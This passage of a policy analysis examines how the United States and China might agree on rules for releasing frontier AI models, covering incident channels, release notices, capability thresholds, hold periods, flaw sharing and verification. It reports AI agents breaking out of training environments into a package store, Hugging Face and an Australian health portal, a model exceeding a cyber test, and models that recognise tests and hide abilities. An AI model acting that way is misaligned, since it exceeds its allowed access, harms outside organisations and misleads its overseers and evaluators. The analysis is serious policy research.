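The statement commits the United States to little more than bringing something to share. Bessent would lose some credibility if his officials arrived with nothing, but he did not promise test results, access to models or a hold period. Announcing what the United States expects does not commit China to anything. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event and called the two countries' joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable, according to the Hong Kong news agency etnet. He did not mention testing in the remarks that etnet reported. Beijing could easily treat testing as part of the "risks and benefits" that it has agreed to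 discuss, but it is not known to have done so.

American secrecy may limit what Bessent's officials can offer. If they described the classified cyber test or the unpublished framework in detail, they would be telling Beijing things they won't tell the American public. They are more likely to start with the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI already describe in their reports. Those methods could still be useful to China's regulator if it adds cyber tests to its filing procedure. In August, a state-linked Chinese account demanded proof that American companies follow the same rules, and a description of how American models are tested might also partly meet that demand.

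The exchange may not lead to anything. The two sides compared their approaches to AI safety in Geneva, and nothing followed. Bessent is also now aiming for less than the protocol he spoke of in May. An exchange of methods fits Trump's reluctance to add guardrails better than a protocol would, since it doesn't add any. But testing before release is much more specific than AI safety in general, and engineers from both countries could discuss it without settling the political questions first.

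### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not present this as an agreement. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The White House had used nearly the same phrase in its fact sheet on the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

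Trump also said that the two countries could cooperate on AI, according to the Chinese account of the meeting. Segye Ilbo's *APEC 계기 만난 트럼프·시진핑...대만·무역·AI 테이블에*, a South Korean report, cites that account and adds that the two sides published no timetable or detailed measures. Bloomberg's report, which appeared in The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, also relied on the Chinese account for the pledge to cooperate on AI. Neither side had announced a major breakthrough at the time.

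Other claims about Shenzhen go further than these accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it did not list any. The phrase "moderate regulations" also circulated after the summit. No known document defines either phrase. They could refer to testing before release, the incident channel, military uses or only a friendly conversation.

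Trump's remarks the next day make it unlikely that the leaders had settled any details. At a White House press conference, he said that the United States and China could work together to establish safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he had already agreed on guardrails, he would have had good reason to announce them. He also said "Whoever wins SI wins", which does not suggest that he had accepted limits on American models.

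The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and once as covering only "major" operations. The difference is large because armies may soon use AI for thousands of minor decisions a day. A written text would have settled which version the leaders meant, but VOA found none.

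This understanding also would not cover model releases, even if both governments confirmed it. It concerns how an army uses AI, whether or not the company that built the model has released it to anyone else. An army could keep a human in charge of every attack while a company published the weights of a model that helps criminals hack hospitals.

The United States, China and Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It deals with nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, oil supplies and the International Criminal Court, according to *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump không thu được nhiều từ cuộc gặp*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The newspaper found that the three leaders said almost nothing about newer issues such as AI.

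### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the session due by November took place. After New York, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, and on 10 November he said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Bloomberg still expected a session there two days before the leaders met, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

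Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting does not mention a separate session. On the day of the summit, a journalist asked China's Commerce Ministry about recent economic contacts. According to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, its spokesman named a video meeting of the new trade council on 13 November and an upcoming meeting of an agricultural working group. He did not mention an AI session in the reported answer, although his ministry had announced the previous one.

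Officials may have met without publicising it. Both governments may also count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The Korea Times suggested in September that the American text referred to the November meeting between Trump and Xi. Or the session may have been postponed because of the dispute over chips. A meeting between officials would matter most for model releases, because a real exchange of testing methods needs specialists and several hours, and the two presidents are unlikely to have discussed the methods in detail over lunch.

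The number of sessions is uncertain. China's Commerce Ministry counts New York as the first, and both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which fits that count. Bloomberg and Yeni Şafak described the November talks as the first. They may disagree only about whether to count a discussion held before the dialogue formally existed.

### Trade officials in charge

In Geneva, security officials and diplomats led the talks. In 2026 both governments assigned AI to their tariff negotiators, He Lifeng and Scott Bessent. The two already met regularly about the trade truce, and both report to leaders who want to keep it, so they can get a decision from the top more easily than technical experts could. This probably helps explain how an incident channel that Washington proposed on a Sunday was in both governments' texts by the end of the week.

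The choice also affects which dangers get attention. The Treasury already works with banks on software flaws, and Bessent's examples of common threats mostly involve hackers and runaway agents. These are good subjects for an incident channel. A rule for releases would also have to cover matters that neither the Treasury nor a trade delegation handles, such as how much help with biology a model can safely give.

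Neither lead negotiator runs the tests that Bessent wants to discuss. Exchanging testing practices would require people from the NSA, CAISI and China's Cyberspace Administration to attend, and neither side has said whether they will.

China's Commerce Ministry would issue the licences under the proposed export controls, which would give it some power over releases. If the talks ever covered open weights, the Chinese team could include the officials who would have to carry out a promise. Bessent is in a weaker position, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick holds the power that the US government used against Anthropic in June. The two men have differed over chip restrictions, although Bessent played this down after Shenzhen and said everyone followed the president's instructions.

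Washington has tried to keep chips out of the AI talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the New York talks that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussions. Excluding chips prevents a repeat of the Geneva talks, where the Americans wanted to discuss AI's dangers and the Chinese wanted to discuss chips. It also means that Bessent cannot use the AI talks to offer looser export controls, which are what Beijing most wants in return for restraint.

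The subjects are much harder to keep apart outside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States and from obtaining them through Singapore and several other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day and said the rules ran counter to the leaders' understandings. Bessent represents the United States in the talks on shared dangers, and Bloomberg reported that his Treasury had helped draft the latest restrictions.

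Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while the US keeps its technological advantage. Bessent's statements support this. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. A Chinese official who hears both messages could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to delay releases is meant to slow China down.

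Putting AI in a trade channel lets trade disputes interrupt the AI talks, which a separate channel would avoid. If Beijing postpones a meeting with Bessent to protest new chip rules, the AI talks stop too. But neither leader wants to lose the truce, so the channel is unlikely to stay closed for long. The leaders met in Shenzhen despite the new rules and kept AI on their agenda, which is modest evidence that the talks can survive a dispute over chips.

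### The planned meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. In September, each said he intended to attend the other's summit. As of 6 December, neither government is known to have put a rule for model releases on the meeting's agenda.

Trade may take up most of the time. The truce, which the two sides extended by two months, now expires in January, and the new chip rules are still in dispute. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Xi's team would need to "negotiate night and day" before Miami with the officials around Trump who are friendlier to China. The promised action plan could put AI in a joint document, but the published accounts from Shenzhen do not specify whether it will cover AI or when the two governments will finish it. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would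 become a shared commitment if both governments included it in their accounts of Miami, as they did with the incident channel in September.

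## What an agreement on release could contain

If the two governments take up model releases, in Miami or later, they could agree on any of five terms. The mildest is an exchange of test methods, which leaves each government free to do what it likes afterwards. Next come notices of releases and incidents, shared thresholds for dangerous abilities, and equal hold periods. The last is to share newly found software flaws, or access to the models that find them, and neither side could take back what it had shared. So far Washington and Beijing have agreed only to open a channel for incidents. The other terms come from companies and analysts, and Bessent has said he expects an exchange of test methods.

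### Exchanging test methods

American officials would explain how their testers check whether a model can, for instance, build a working attack on a browser, and Chinese officials would explain their own tests. MacCarthy wants the talks to start with this exchange, with no agreement expected at this stage, and to work towards common tests later. China would gain cyber tests that its filing procedure mostly lacks, which would make its regulator better at noticing a dangerous model before a company publishes the weights. That improvement is probably worth more to the United States than anything it could learn about Chinese methods.

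It isn't clear who would do the explaining. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can test a frontier model have no power over its release. CAISI has the most testing experience in the US government but has no power over releases. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, though several of its members do.

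The same analysis suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with than hacking, because neither government wants third parties to have such weapons, while the United States already accuses China of hacking American infrastructure. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also developed a filter for nuclear requests, and other American developers are learning the method. So a method can be shared without the secrets behind it, at least among Americans.

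Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it, and people in Washington easily take this argument for a bid to get American technology. The two sides could avoid this problem by practising on a model that both can download. If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Lab ran the same test on Kimi K3 and got different scores, they could work out why without anyone giving access to a closed model. This would work for tests of ability, but they would learn little about the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT, which run on the companies' own servers.

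### Accepting the other side's results

In a more ambitious version, each country would accept the other's test results. The commentator Zhang Yue proposes this in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* to spare companies entering the other country's market a second set of tests. The United States and China already do something similar for aircraft.

Under the 2005 US-China *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety*, the two countries' aviation authorities would first study each other's standards and systems. If they agreed that these were "sufficiently equivalent or compatible" in a technical field, they would write procedures for accepting each other's findings in that field. The agreement itself did not oblige the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept any Chinese approval. The procedures for aircraft design and production came twelve years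 later.

Under the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), a finding that the American or Chinese aviation authority makes under the other's laws counts as if the other had made it. A Chinese inspector therefore applies American rules to an aircraft part bound for the United States, and the FAA relies on the inspector's competence. The authorities check each other's work by auditing a sample of past approvals, mostly on paper. Each must tell the other about significant changes to its laws, standards or key staff, and either can withdraw on 60 days' notice. The FAA also keeps a list of *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*, which helps determine how much of a Chinese approval it reviews itself.

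Copying this arrangement for AI would be hard. China's aviation authority had adopted most of the FAA's regulations since 2005, and Transportation Today's *FAA, China recognize each other's regulation systems* called the 2017 deal largely symbolic for that reason. The two countries have no such shared rules for AI, and a Chinese tester could not apply the American cyber test because it is classified. Aircraft makers also wanted to sell in both countries, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve China and, as MacCarthy notes, China has approved no American model. Some AI models also perform differently when they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting aircraft parts.

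The order of the steps does carry over. The two governments could first assess each other's testing in one narrow field, such as whether a model can help with nuclear weapons, and then decide whether to accept the results. If that also took twelve years, the tests would have changed many times before either government accepted a result.

### Notice before a release

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of missile launches, without limiting the launches. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile. For a submarine, the notice need only name a body of water or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area. The side giving notice decides how large an impact area to declare.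 The notice stays valid for four days, and a side that cancels the launch doesn't have to say so. Either country can leave the agreement on 12 months' notice.

The history of the 1988 US-Soviet agreement on notice of missile launches is encouraging for anyone who wants a small agreement with China. Washington and Moscow had agreed in September 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and eight months later the missile agreement specified notices to send through them. The American and Chinese governments likewise now have a channel but have not agreed what to send through it. Washington and Moscow had also already drafted similar wording on notice in the much larger START arms talks. According to Reagan Library (1988), the Americans proposed in mid-May to take that provision out and agree on it separately, and the two foreign ministers signed it on 31 May.

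The agreement has also lasted. In 2023, Washington said it would stop giving Moscow data on the location and status of US missiles. A Russian deputy foreign minister then said that Russia would keep sending launch notices and had noted that the United States intended to do the same, according to China Daily.

A notice for AI could give the planned date, the form of release and the broad field in which the model is dangerous, without test scores. Beijing could then tell its banks to prepare. Washington would hear about a Chinese open-weight release before the files went online, after which a warning would come too late. China's Commerce Ministry already receives advance registrations for such releases, so it would have information to share. But the US government would know only what companies chose to tell it under the voluntary framework.

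A more basic problem with the missile comparison is that the two kinds of notice serve different purposes. The other side detects a missile launch within minutes and might take it for an attack, so advance notice prevents a fatal mistake. A model release carries no such risk, and notice would instead give defenders time to prepare. A week or a month would be more useful than 24 hours, which is far too little time for a bank to repair its software.

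A longer warning might also give groups time to prepare fraudulent accounts to distil a strong model, or to try to steal its weights before release. But companies already give a good deal of warning. OpenAI said on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities, nearly four weeks before it began the release. A notice to Beijing would have added little to that warning. It would matter more for a model that a company planned to publish without announcing it first.

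### Notice after an incident

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on how serious an incident would have to be for the two countries to use the new channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

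The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a good test of these definitions because OpenAI later described how it happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the dates from OpenAI's own talk. The agents came from experimental models that OpenAI was still training, and they first broke into the company's internal store of software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Would a duty to warn have arisen? |
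|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent finds that it can write files to the internal store | No, since nothing had left the company |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet indirectly | Only under a very strict rule, and OpenAI took no recorded action |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrative control of the store | The same |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI revokes stolen credentials and repairs the flaw | Yes, if a rule covered loss of control inside a company |
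| Later in July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and learns that its agents had attacked the platform | Yes under Triolo's trigger; probably not under Chan's |

OpenAI learned from Hugging Face, the victim, that it was responsible for the attack. When it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, Hugging Face had already done so because someone had used them in the attack. A duty that began only when a company knew it had harmed an outsider would therefore have begun very late, and it would have given the company a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

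It is better to count from 4 July, because by then OpenAI knew that something in its training systems had broken through its security, even if it didn't yet know about Hugging Face. California's 15-day limit would have allowed a report as late as 19 July. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 7 July if its law had been in force and had covered the case. Willison was already writing publicly about the attack on 22 July, so a notice sent to Beijing at the end of the Californian period would have been about three days ahead of the news.

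Whether Washington would have owed China a notice depends on the trigger in the agreement, since both companies are American. Chan's trigger would probably not apply, because nobody has reported harm on the scale of a closed hospital. Triolo's would, because it covers access to resources in either country. Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, so Beijing had some reason to ask whether the agents had changed any files.

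For the notice to reach Beijing, OpenAI would first have had to tell a federal agency, which no federal law specifically required, and that agency would then have had to tell Beijing. Nobody has said which agency it would be. Bessent leads the talks, but his staff is small and the Treasury isn't traditionally a major player in AI. The cybersecurity agency CISA seems a more natural choice, and CAISI could explain what the model had done. China's internet regulator already collects incident reports. Triolo says that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold, and probably some technical staff to do the work.

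An episode in Australia suggests that a channel for telling China about AI incidents would depend heavily on a US rule requiring companies to report them. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June and that the government heard of it only in September. Australia is a US ally, so China could hardly expect to hear of an incident sooner if companies did not have to report it.

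Companies and governments will be reluctant to send notices, since doing so means admitting a failure and may point others to a flaw they can exploit. The first notice could leave out the flaw and cover only what happened, when, and the fact that no government had ordered it. That last assurance would matter most. If the agents had entered a Chinese bank in July, Beijing would have seen a skilled intrusion from American servers and could easily have suspected the NSA.

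It might not have believed a denial. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the US and China need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular notices of minor incidents would help build that habit, which is a reason to set the threshold for notices closer to Triolo's than to Chan's.

### Shared thresholds for dangerous ability

With a shared threshold, both governments would name an ability, and no company in either country could release a model that has it without adequate safeguards. Each government would give up deciding alone where the danger starts, but it would know that the other country's companies were held to the same limit.

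The figure of 10^26 training operations would be a poor choice for an agreement, even though SB 53 and China's draft export controls both use it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power than that to train, often much less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier.

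On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed basing limits instead on how far AI exceeds human ability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The proposed measure, perplexity together with other evaluations, comes from a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

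Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers can calculate perplexity after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply before anyone used the model.

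Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

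The numbers reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* support his case well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

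Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it matters. They might rely more on reinforcement learning to get around the limit, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likes perplexity as one measure among several, but he points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

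InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes the figures are hard to compare between companies. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's numbers, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Kaplan would combine benchmarks run after all training is finished with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, external auditors based in the companies, and a record of how much AI is speeding up research. This combination is more sensible than a single number, but it would be much harder to write into an agreement with China.

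A ceiling on ability would also affect the two countries unequally. The leading country reaches it first and has to wait, while the other keeps advancing until it gets there too. If American companies were ten months ahead and needed ten months to develop adequate monitoring, Chinese companies would catch up in that time. Beijing therefore has more reason to favor a ceiling than a pause of equal length, and Washington has less.

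The Trump administration would probably refuse a general ceiling. After the September summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Khalid, referring to the NSA's plans for Claude Mythos, argues that China won't forgo abilities that the United States is already preparing to use.

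A threshold that applied only to release would avoid much of this, because both governments could keep whatever models they have. It could also be narrow. No company makes money from selling help with biological weapons, so a shared rule against releasing models that provide it would do little to weaken either side's position in the race. The two governments could adopt a definition like OpenAI's public, plainly worded description of a critical cyber ability without revealing their tests. They would disagree about borderline models but could agree about the obvious ones.

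### Equal hold periods

Under a shared hold, such as the catch-up period *Before parity* proposes, companies in both countries would wait the same amount of time, say 30 days, before each release. Each country would give up some weeks of sales or influence with every new model, and defenders would have those weeks to make repairs.

The reduction in the American lead is easy to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, thirty days of progress is 14 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 1.2 points. If the United States leads by ten months, a little more than most recent estimates, and both countries improve at the same rate, its lead is about 11.7 points.

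| Who holds each release for 30 days | American lead in released models | In index points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 months | 11.7 |
| The United States only | 9 months | 10.5 |
| Both countries | 10 months | 11.7 |

The United States would lose that month only once. Every American model would come out 30 days late, so the gap would fall to nine months and stay there. The loss would be smaller if the company would have spent some of the 30 days testing anyway. It would also be smaller the more Chinese developers depend on distillation, because they would have to wait for the American model too.

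A difference of 1.2 points is small compared with the 3-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.6 Sonnet on Anthropic's version of the index. It is also well within the margin of error for a single model. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

But the pace may have changed since. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At double the earlier pace, or 28 points a year, a lead of 11.7 points would last only five months, and a one-sided 30-day hold would use up 2.3 points, a fifth of the lead instead of a tenth.

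All of these figures describe released models. A hold on release doesn't stop development, since the company can still use the waiting model to build the next one. Anthropic evidently kept building better models while it held others back. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest one on sale.

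Beijing has good reason to be suspicious of equal holds on release. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration, so the side with the stronger unreleased model may gain more from each month of waiting. In that case, the gap between the two sides' public models would stay at ten months while the gap between their unreleased models grew.

A hold on internal use would address the problem more directly. Amodei announced one for Anthropic on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. He also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt, and that no outsider can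 check whether it follows the rule.

That objection is stronger between two rival governments than within one country. Officials in Beijing cannot see what a team in San Francisco is using from day to day. Even with a hold on release, the other side would see only when the 30 days ended and would have to trust the stated starting date. A shared hold on release is still the easier of the two to agree on, and it can give defenders time, but it should not be presented to either public as a slowdown.

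A hold on release has a downside for companies. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's hold was about four times as long as the one in the table, and no competitor had to do the same.

### Sharing flaws and defensive access

The month of waiting does little for a country if its defenders can't learn what flaws the new model has found. Under the last term, each side's companies would therefore report serious flaws in software that the other side depends on, or let some of the other side's security teams use their models for defence. According to Khalid, the agenda for the September talks included a proposal for laboratories in both countries to share data on threats. Zhang asks whether companies should warn each other directly when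 a frontier model has a serious vulnerability that could affect users worldwide.

At present the United States would give more than it got, because its models are better at finding software flaws. China would get repairs to the software of its banks and utilities, while the United States would at first get mainly some protection from accidents that spread across borders. The exchange would become more equal once a Chinese model reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which could happen this winter.

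American officials would worry about who sees the reports. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so a warning to a Chinese software maker would soon reach the Chinese government. Its intelligence services could use the flaw before Americans had repaired their own systems. China could raise a similar concern about the United States, whose government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use.

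Sorting the flaws by who uses the software would remove most of this danger. If nearly all the users are Chinese, the details give Chinese spies nothing to use against Americans, and American companies can send them to China at once. For software that both countries use, such as Linux, the finder would tell only its maintainers, and the two governments would learn of the flaw when a fix was ready. The agreement would have to be limited to the most serious flaws, since maintainers already could not keep up with what Mythos Preview found in the spring.

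Direct access to the models is harder to defend. A Chinese security team that can use Mythos to find flaws in its own bank's systems can also use it to find flaws in an American bank's, and can train another model on Mythos's answers. Ownership rules and identity checks would do little to stop an approved user from doing either.

Anthropic or OpenAI could instead run the model and hand over only the results. The Chinese side would name commercial or open-source products that its banks rely on, and would not have to send any private code or describe its networks. These searches don't have to be expensive, as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD showed. Beijing would still have to trust that the Americans had reported everything they found.

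## How compliance could be checked

How much each government could verify for itself depends on how a company makes its model available. A foreign government can examine open weights as soon as they are published, but it may never learn about a model that a company uses only internally.

| Form of availability | What a foreign government can see unaided | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The date, the files, and what the model can do without safeguards | How long the company used it first |
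| Paid public access | The date, and how the model behaves with its safeguards on | What it can do without them, and quiet changes to the model |
| Restricted release | Whatever the company and its partners announce | The full list of users, what they do, and which safeguards apply |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Whether the model exists at all |

When a model's weights are open, a foreign government can download the model and run any test it likes without telling the developer. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Chinese open-weight models in 2026. Beijing can't do this with Claude or ChatGPT, so Washington is better placed to check Chinese releases than Beijing is to check American ones. That advantage shrinks whenever a Chinese company withholds a model's weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship model.

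Beijing can still question American public models through proxies, but their answers are weaker evidence of compliance. A dishonest company might recognise a tester from the questions or the internet address and fake the model's answers (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). A tester who gets a dangerous answer also can't tell whether the safeguards were weak or the company had removed them through training.

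A developer's internal use of a model leaves the fewest traces. Satellites can find a data centre but don't show which model it runs. Outsiders know about "Model 2", an unreleased model slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered it in August.

Advance notice of a public or open-weight release is the easiest term to check because each side can compare the date of the notice with the date the model appears. The governments could also check a 30-day hold period if they counted it from the notice rather than from a start date the company states. They could check a limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models, but only loosely for models offered only as a service.

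Checking whether either country has withheld incident notices or reports of software flaws requires access to its companies, because nobody abroad would know unless a victim spoke up. Washington may not know what US companies have withheld either. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that the September Accord doesn't require companies to inform regulators of safety problems.

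American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban needed inspections, which could also be used for spying. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise cover model releases and leave out internal use.

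### Trusting the other side's tests

For served models, each government would have to rely largely on tests run in the other country, and these can mislead even when everyone is honest. The results depend heavily on how much effort the tester makes. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, and a tester who stopped after ten might well have reported that Claude Mythos Preview found nothing serious. Scores can also be too high if a model's training data overlaps with the test questions, a concern mentioned in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

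The model itself may mislead its testers. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognised a test could hide an ability, and the testers would report in good faith that it was safe. If the ability was discovered after release, the other government would struggle to tell whether the testers had been misled or had lied.

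Sharing more detail makes a result easier to check, but some details are dangerous to share. Testers use special techniques to draw out a model's full abilities, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. An early one was to tell the model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues add that a precise test for a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants to build that ability a target. Asia Society explains that American officials also worry that a published cybersecurity threshold could reveal sensitive information about US cyber operations.

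The two sides would also have to agree on which version of a model to test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers normally run cyber tests without the safeguards that protect the released model. Testing without safeguards is right for open-weight models. For a served model, the public's risk also depends on how well the safeguards work, so an agreement would need results both with and without them. For example, a single result could not have described both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

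Testing the unprotected version can itself cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default. If the tester had been Chinese and the victim an American company, the test could have caused the kind of incident that the new channel is meant to handle.

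### What METR could and could not confirm

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, with very different access. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier.

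Their best guess was that Anthropic was right in its main claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

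The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the public version would probably have overestimated how well Anthropic's monitoring worked.

The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If an evaluator with that much data can say only that it is plausible a threshold was crossed, two rival governments could spend months arguing over whether a model had crossed one.

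An evaluator's request for records can also lead a company to improve them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but made no redactions. In November it could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that the redactions in its accompanying study removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Beijing would get a conclusion from an American organisation without all the evidence for it. Washington would get even less evidence from China because, according to Delo, many of the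 best technical experts there work at private institutes that can't require companies to show them their most advanced models.

### Proposals for verification

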